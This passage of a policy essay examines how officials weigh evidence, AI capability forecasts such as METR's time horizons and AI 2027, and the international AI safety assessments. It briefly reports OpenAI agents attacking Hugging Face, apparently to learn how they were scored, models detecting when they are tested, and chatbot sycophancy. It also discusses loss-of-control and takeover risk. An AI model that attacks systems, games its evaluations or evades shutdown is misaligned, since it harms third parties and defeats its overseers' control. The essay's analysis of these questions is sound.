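Participants changed their estimates more after good news than after equally bad news, and they gave too little weight to the width of a study's confidence interval. Vivalt and Coville simulated how these biases would affect a typical participant who saw six studies of cash payments. The participant would be slightly too optimistic, expecting enrolment to rise by 4.5 points where Bayes' rule gives 4.1. They would also be much too confident, because the range in which they were 95% sure the effect lay would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

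The data behind this are noisy. Only 55% of the responses gave a $k$ between 0 and 1, where any sensible answer should fall, and both biases lost statistical significance in some versions of the analysis. Officials, aid staff and researchers seemed about equally biased, but the survey included only about 80 officials, so it could have missed a modest difference.

Participants took uncertainty into account when money was at stake. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide a small fund between cash payments, school meals and more research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Seeing larger effects raised the share given to cash payments by 7.1 percentage points, and seeing wider confidence intervals lowered it by 8.4 points.

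The way a study's precision is presented may also matter. In a follow-up with online workers, not officials, participants responded more sensibly to a study's sample size than to a confidence interval that conveyed the same precision. They would also pay more for a 99% interval than for the equivalent 95% one, although each can be calculated from the other. If officials respond similarly, assessors may convey a result's uncertainty better by stating how few people were in the study than by giving a confidence interval.

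### Routine and proof

Even an official who reads a result correctly and likes it may not act on it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. Most tested a letter or online message, such as a request to pay a traffic fine. In 21 trials the city reworded a message it already sent, and in the other 52 it sent a new one. Conditions for using the evidence were very favourable, because city staff had helped to design each trial, lawyers and managers had approved it, and the scientists had presented the results to the city.

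Cities adopted the version they had tested in 27% of cases. Whether they did depended much less on the test results than one might expect.

| Type of trial | Share in which the city adopted the new version |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect was negative | 25% |
| Positive, not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
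| City's contact for the trial had left | 19% |
| Contact still worked for the city | 33% |
| City had sent no such message before | 12% |
| City already sent a similar message | 67% |

The gap between the last two rows is by far the largest. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to inertia. If a city already sends a letter, the person responsible for it only has to change the words. If the letter was new, somebody has to find staff and a budget for it, and usually nobody does. The cities that dropped new messages mostly sent nothing afterwards, even when the trial had gone well. Paper and postage costs don't seem to be the reason, because the pattern was similar for online messages.

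The cities did not choose at random which messages to create, so departments that already sent letters may have differed in other ways. The gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, which rules out some of these differences, but not all, as the cause. With only 73 trials, the difference between 17% and 38% could be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real and fairly important effect of the evidence. Still, city employees who had not adopted a successful message, along with officials elsewhere, said that having leaders make adoption a priority would help most, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful changes.

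The Brazilian results fit this explanation. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed them and found that the information session seemed to have more effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, although other explanations are possible. Weiss's interviews had similarly suggested that policy often grows out of what an office already does.

### What each party cites

*Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) linked documents from congressional committees and American think tanks to the scientific papers they cite. Democrats cited science nearly twice as often as Republicans in the committees and five times as often in the think tanks (Ruiz-Branch, *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science*). The gap also appeared within individual policy areas, so differences in the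 subjects the parties work on do not fully explain it. Furnas and colleagues also surveyed more than 3,000 people in and around American policy-making and found that Republicans trusted scientists less than Democrats did.

The parties also mostly cite different papers. A follow-up by Furnas and Wang (2026), *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, examined the papers that both parties cite. According to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*, the documents contained about 425,000 citations to nearly 200,000 papers, and only 6.7% of those papers were cited by both parties. The overlap would be fairly low even if politics played no role, because the average paper had just over two citations, and a paper with only one cannot have been cited by both parties.

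In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, Furnas says that the parties cite some of the same economists on tax but share few sources on race, gender or climate resilience. The lack of shared sources on those last three subjects fits Sarewitz's view that each side in a value conflict can assemble its own sound facts. The overlap on tax fits it less well, because Democrats and Republicans also want different things from the tax system.

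As with any count of citations, these figures do not show influence, and a committee may cite a paper only to attack it.

### Officials and the public on AI

There is much less research on how officials respond to evidence about AI. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, but most wanted the government to regulate it. Support for regulation was higher among Democrats, but it rose to a majority among Republicans between the two surveys. The timing suggests that ChatGPT and the publicity around it had some effect, but the surveys can't separate the effect of any risk assessment from that of the news. AI has also changed so much since 2023 that the survey percentages are probably out of date.

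Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) describe an experiment on lawmakers in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails offered expert information and others told a story about someone whom AI had affected. The stories engaged legislators about as well as the expert information did, even though the subject is technical. This result concerns only attention, since legislators can click on a link without believing what it says or voting for it.

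The best-known framing experiment on AI studied members of the public rather than officials. Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm AI already does, such as discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased people's worry about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms, which concerned them more throughout.

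This is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. It is weaker evidence about governments, because legislatures have limited days in session and regulators have limited staff. Extinction warnings could therefore displace work on biased systems even if every official cared about both. Reading a few headlines is also very different from being exposed to several years of lobbying and press coverage.

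### Disputes over the problem itself

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers set the question in advance. The Danish councillors had to say which school did better on parents' satisfaction. They could not argue, as a real council might well do, that satisfaction is a poor measure of a school or that it matters more whether rich and poor children are taught together. The Brazilian mayors already wanted to collect more tax.

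The disease experiment varied framing only in the sense of wording. If 4,000 of 12,000 patients survive, 8,000 die, so anyone whose choice depends on the description is being inconsistent. But deaths per ton of coal and deaths per miner are different quantities, and a union leader who prefers the second is not making a mistake. Psychologists can score answers to a table of four numbers because one answer is correct, but they can't score a disagreement about whether GM crops are mainly a question of food safety or of who controls farming.

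The experiments therefore mostly test the linear model's second premise, that people will accept facts once scientists have established them well enough. This premise seems to hold fairly well for tax letters but badly for the minimum wage. The experiments hardly test the third premise, that people who accept the same facts will largely agree on what to do.

Researchers could test the effect of disputes over how a problem is defined more directly, for example by giving opponents of a technology one of two equally rigorous assessments, one answering the regulator's question and the other the opponents' own, and comparing how willing each group is to accept an unwelcome result. Even then, officials complete a survey in half an hour with no one lobbying them, while the parties to a real dispute may spend years trying to get their definition of the problem written into law.

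## What can forecasts of advanced AI tell a government?

A government that wants to prepare for advanced AI needs to know about systems nobody has built yet, so it has to rely on forecasts rather than finished trials like the ones the mayors in Brazil heard about. Forecasters extend past trends, survey experts, hold tournaments or write scenarios, and each method is prone to different errors.

### Extending a trend

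The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors study its chart as obsessively as AI researchers do. The chart plots each model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, not by how long the AI works on it.

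*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR hires professionals to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the probability of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the time horizon, and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is 50%.

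Suppose the horizon is one hour today, and a government wants to know when AI will manage a month of work, or about 167 hours. The horizon must double $\log_2 167 \approx 7.4$ times. That would take 52 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 30 months if each takes four.

Both rates have some support. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and projected that it would reach 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling every 131 days since 2023, or just over four months. The older set of tasks gave 165 days for the same period. Changing the tasks therefore shortens the wait in this example from 40 months to 32.

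The starting point is also uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take 15 months to reach 167 hours from 12 hours, 20 months from 5.3 hours, and five months from 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved nearly every task METR gave it. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

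METR soon ran out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it estimated a time horizon of about 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential growth has continued on work that a computer can check, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement.

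METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow seems more solid than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% after allowing for errors in the human times, but that the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals.

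A steady rate in the past may not last, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Small changes in the rate can also change a forecast substantially. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows from one hour to 167 hours in about 30 months. If each doubling after the first takes 10% less time than the one before, this takes about 22 months, and if each takes 10% more, about 41. In the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, changing the equivalent assumption can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

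The main reason to expect faster doublings is that AI now helps to build AI. METR investigated this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But a government can't check these estimates for itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

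### From task length to harm

The cognitive scientist Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar for most jobs. Mythos Preview succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of about 16 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 4 hours. These figures imply that $b$ is about 1, and the curve then gives about 50 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%. The last figure is little more than a guess, since METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure reliability that high. How much reliability matters depends on the use. An accountant needs software that nearly always works, while a hacker who can try a thousand targets may need only one success in ten.

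Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. It estimated that one 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even in software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. The people METR timed were also new to the code, so they took longer than someone who works on it every day. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes from problems like these, and from the small sample of people, that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

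Data from real work show fast progress from a low starting level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

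Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares data from companies' internal work with METR's benchmark. At 80% success, Naam estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. The exact ratios are doubtful because the two companies chose what to measure and publish, and Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks. But the gap is large enough that an official should not read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work.

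A time horizon doesn't directly measure danger either. In the Red Book's terms, it might contribute to hazard identification, but it leaves out exposure and the relation between dose and harm. For example, writing a payroll system and breaking into a power company could both take a skilled person a month. To estimate the harm from the break-in, an assessor would need to know who can use the model, what safeguards they would have to get around, and whether the power company's defenders have the same model. The time horizon also doesn't show whether a model would pursue goals that nobody gave it.

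### Surveys of experts

A government could ask AI researchers when they expect various advances. In the largest published survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace's team asked about every *occupation* instead, the combined answers didn't reach 50% until 2116.

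An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers don't have a settled forecast and form one in response to the wording. The aid officials' choices similarly depended on whether treatments were described as "saving" people or leaving them dead. A survey one year earlier had put the date for tasks at 2060. The median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad ranged from 5% to 10%, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question.

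Surveys have done better on narrower questions. In 2016, Grace's team asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones, such as writing high school essays. Seven years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the predictions had been about right overall. Researchers probably predict the next few steps in their own field better than they predict the economy, which depends on many things they don't study.

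### Tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test who is good at prediction. Participants give the probability that each event will happen by a set date, and the organisers score them. A common measure is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. People with excellent records in earlier tournaments are called superforecasters. A 2015 study, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead.

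In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, applied the method to threats to humanity. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams and read other teams' arguments. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

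No one can score those answers in time to be useful, so the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting what other forecasters would say. This encourages thought, but also guessing the consensus. The shorter-term questions did get answers. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts had given 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025, giving Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works well for coups and elections but can fail when a technology improves faster than it used to.

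AI systems have since started making forecasts themselves. In September 2026, one won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for forecasting world events, and others came second and fifth. Ministers may soon be able to get good, cheap forecasts of next year's events, but AI systems don't know what will happen by 2100 any more than people do.

### The record so far

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including some of his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

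| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR horizon of 3 hours at 80% success by end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| 4% of work tasks done with AI help by end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
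| Combined annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about AI progress on FrontierMath, but his forecast was still far too low. He says this was mainly because he doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra, who works at METR, made a similar mistake in January 2026, when she guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, the estimate for the best model had risen from 5 hours to 12, and she thought her guess was much too low.

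Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. The research group Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on the maths benchmark FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%), though 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. The errors are therefore mostly in forecasts of how AI performs on tests and how much companies can charge for it, which are not the quantities a finance or health ministry most needs.

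An official could correct for the bias by moving every expert forecast earlier. This would have worked well since 2025, but it would have made a 2016 prediction by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton worse. He said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five to ten years, and hospitals still need radiologists. I would trust the correction more for benchmark scores than for anything that depends on hospitals, courts or voters changing what they do.

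### *AI 2027*

A *scenario* is a detailed story of one possible future. The most widely read one about AI, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025. In it, an American company automates its own research during 2027 and soon has AI far beyond human ability. China steals one of the company's models, and the two countries race. In one ending, the Americans keep racing and the AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down long enough to bring it under control.

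The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a forecaster at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project. His team wrote the story one period at a time, working out what would follow from the previous period, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

Detail helps readers see how events might connect, but it also makes a story less likely. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole plot has about an 11% chance. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would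 happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high.

The title caused a related misunderstanding. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, or mode. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were somewhat later, because the technology could take decades longer than expected but could not arrive before 2025. Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Many readers took 2027 as the prediction, and in November 2025 the authors added a note explaining the difference.

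*AI 2027* reached the White House quickly. In May 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government might have to call for a pause, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The scenario supports this worry as well as its own warning about losing control of AI. A reader afraid of losing control will notice that racing ends in extinction, while a reader afraid of China will notice that China steals the model and stays only months behind, and that America is in the lead even in the hopeful ending.

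Vance's remark is evidence that he knew of the scenario, but it doesn't show that the scenario changed a decision. The administration's AI plan that July was titled *Winning the Race*, as one would have expected without the scenario.

Critics gained a new argument in late 2025, when Kokotajlo said that his median had moved to around 2030. The AI Futures Project then published a revised model that put fully automated programming about three years later than its April model had. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, suggested renaming AI 2027. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but having a year in the title makes every revision look like backing down.

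The dates then moved back. Todd reports that events have gone 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of its period. It underestimated revenue, giving the leading company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Naam's comparison found that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100, although its authors had warned of such a gap.

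Officials should also not treat the scenario and METR's chart as independent forecasts. The AI Futures Project, whose office is one floor above METR's, has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

The authors said in 2025 that *AI 2027* was not a recommendation, but by July 2026 they had made one. According to Axios' *First look*, they proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best people at everything, until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, with companies disclosing nearly everything except the models themselves. In Pielke's terms, they had openly become issue advocates.

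Kokotajlo took a narrower version to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate all AI research by the end of 2028. He asked for much more transparency, and for companies to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from around half to, for example, 10%. He relied less on the scenario than on an incident that summer, in which about a thousand of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Senators could question him more easily about something that had already happened than about a predicted date.

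### Facts or worldview?

Forecasters may disagree about AI risk for reasons other than knowing different things, so a government that brings them together may not get them to converge. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

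Each group could explain the other's arguments, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, but they disagreed about how quickly it would matter. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450. Their estimates of the probability of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, defined more broadly, were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

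Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would reduce the disagreement between the groups. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar evaluator that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but even this would have reduced the disagreement only slightly. The sceptics thought that a prediction as extraordinary as human extinction needed very strong evidence, and that people usually adapt to new technologies. The worried participants thought that the arrival of something more capable than humans had no good precedent, so past adaptation was weak evidence about what would happen.

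These are differences of worldview, but not of values in Sarewitz's sense, because everyone involved wanted humanity to survive. They resemble the people in Pielke's building who all want to avoid the tornado, except that they disagree about how to interpret the evidence of danger. More evidence could in principle settle the dispute, but much of the decisive evidence might arrive too late to use, which is part of what makes the evidence dilemma hard. The study had only 22 participants, chosen for their opposing views, so it may exaggerate how hard such disagreements are to resolve.

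Track records are of limited help in judging these forecasts. When the institute checked the short-term questions from its 2022 tournament, it found no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy and how much they worried about AI in the long run. The superforecasters' repeated underestimates of AI progress count against the part of the sceptics' case that depended on slow progress, but not against the expectation that people will manage to control capable AI.

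Since 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel, LEAP, through which it asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions at regular intervals. Several of the forecasts that Todd scored come from it. Unlike a single survey, a panel like this can show whether people who disagree are slowly converging.

People who share most of a worldview can still react differently to the same evidence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano responded to METR's report on Anthropic by warning that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and calling for a pause. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier too. Mowshowitz is also very worried, but he thought the report mostly confirmed what the companies had already been saying publicly. He put the chance that AI fully automates its own research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

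## What is disputed about the international assessments of AI?

Governments have also turned to two large international groups of scientists for assessments of AI, as they did for climate change. One group writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is a scientific panel at the United Nations. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

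*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres told the UN panel at its first meeting that its work would help officials move from competing claims to shared facts, and then to workable solutions. This sequence follows the linear model. The panel's critics, however, mostly accept that the harms it describes are real. They object to how it defines AI, whose evidence it relies on and which problems it puts first.

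### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and agents that can do many kinds of tasks.

Just over thirty people wrote the report, and outside specialists read the early drafts. Senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then commented on a combined draft. So did an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States. The writers decide which comments to accept, Bengio has final responsibility, and no government approves the text.

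The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio's team dropped these subjects to focus on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, where uncertainty is greatest, and to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work on AI's wider effects.

The evidence for these risks varies a lot. Criminals and state-linked hackers already use AI, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence is less direct for biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build one. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for young workers in fields such as writing. They also found that models had become better at detecting when someone is testing them, so a test may miss a dangerous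 ability.

The report describes ways to manage these risks, such as using several safeguards at once, but makes no policy recommendations. Some of its figures soon went out of date. It used evidence from before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By May 2026, METR estimated that the best model could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, with an 80% success rate.

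### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year the panel presents a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new meeting of governments, companies and others. The resolution excludes military uses of AI from the panel's work.

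The UN General Assembly adopted this resolution in August 2025 without a vote. Six months later, the United States objected strongly to the panel's appointment, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The appointment passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

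The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel (2026) describes it as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail. Neither the UN nor any government approves the report.

The panel's central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel also found that a few countries and companies control the technology. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies built 91% of the notable models of 2025.

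Much of the report is about who benefits from AI. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and the screening prevented blindness because clinics were already there to treat patients. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. The panel also lists questions it can't yet answer confidently, such as how much easier AI makes it to build biological weapons and whether existing rules for AI work.

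The two reports agree on a good deal, but a government should not treat this as independent confirmation. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the panel cites that report for several of its main points.

The assessments also use the term "loss of control" differently. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first brief on a single subject, the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said that the three conditions for losing control of AI had now occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had concluded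 that AI systems were not yet capable enough to pose this risk.

The change comes partly from the incident, which was new evidence, and partly from a different definition of "loss of control". The Safety Report reserves the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The UN brief applies it whenever people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition, though it arguably meets the UN brief's.

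### Advice without recommendations

Journalists at the July launch asked repeatedly why the panel recommended nothing. According to the UN's automatic transcript, Bengio answered that truth and preferences differ and that mixing them distorts the truth. He gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. He thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work, and the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy. Ressa added that leaving them out makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

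The panel does not always separate evidence from policy advice. In its report, it calls a move from moderating content to regulating how platforms work the "most urgent governance shift required", and it finds that legal incentives "are needed" to make chatbots safer. Both may be good ideas, but experiments on how well chatbots persuade people cannot show that a government ought to act on them, because that also depends on values, such as how much the government values free expression. Readers who share the panel's priorities will probably not notice this, while others may see what Pielke calls stealth advocacy. The panel could avoid the problem by making such statements conditional. It could say, for instance, that a government wanting to reduce manipulation would achieve more by regulating platform design than by removing posts.

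Complete separation would also leave assessors unaware of the options officials are considering, which the Red Book committee wanted to avoid. The UN panel intends to consider the Dialogue's discussions and accept new tasks from governments, which may partly solve this problem.

### How the panel defines AI

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that official definitions of AI have gradually removed the people who build it. The comparison starts with definitions from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

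| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | a system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| UN panel, 2026 | not mentioned | systems produce outputs "with varying degrees of autonomy" |

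The panel also defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio thinks this makes AI seem to come from nowhere. The "experience" is largely the work of writers and artists, some of whom are suing over its use. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or excessive flattery, to prolong conversations. In Salvaggio's account, companies trained models on human approval, which strengthened the flattery, and executives released the models anyway. Governments that adopt the panel's wording may therefore overlook the people they could hold responsible.

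But a definition doesn't have to assign responsibility. The EU's definition leaves out who sets the objectives, but other articles of the same law impose duties on the companies that supply and use AI. The panel discusses developers at length elsewhere, noting that companies design most of the safety tests of their own models, and that private firms decide what data to train on and when to release a model.

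Restoring "human-defined" could even make the definition worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them, an objective nobody had given them. If a law covered only systems with human-defined objectives, a company might argue that the law did not apply to such a case, although a company can be responsible for behaviour it didn't intend.

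Salvaggio is right about the sentence on sycophancy, which attributes a motive to chatbots and omits the training that produced the behaviour. Salvaggio suggests learning from the IPCC, which attributes global warming to human activity. But the IPCC does this in its findings, and its definition of climate change also includes natural causes. The UN panel could likewise keep a broad definition and, in its findings, trace each harm to particular decisions.

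### Consensus, evidence and priorities

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden raised different objections a week after the launch, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They note that the panel says its job is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but that readers can't tell what its 40 members disagreed about or how the panel made decisions when they disagreed.

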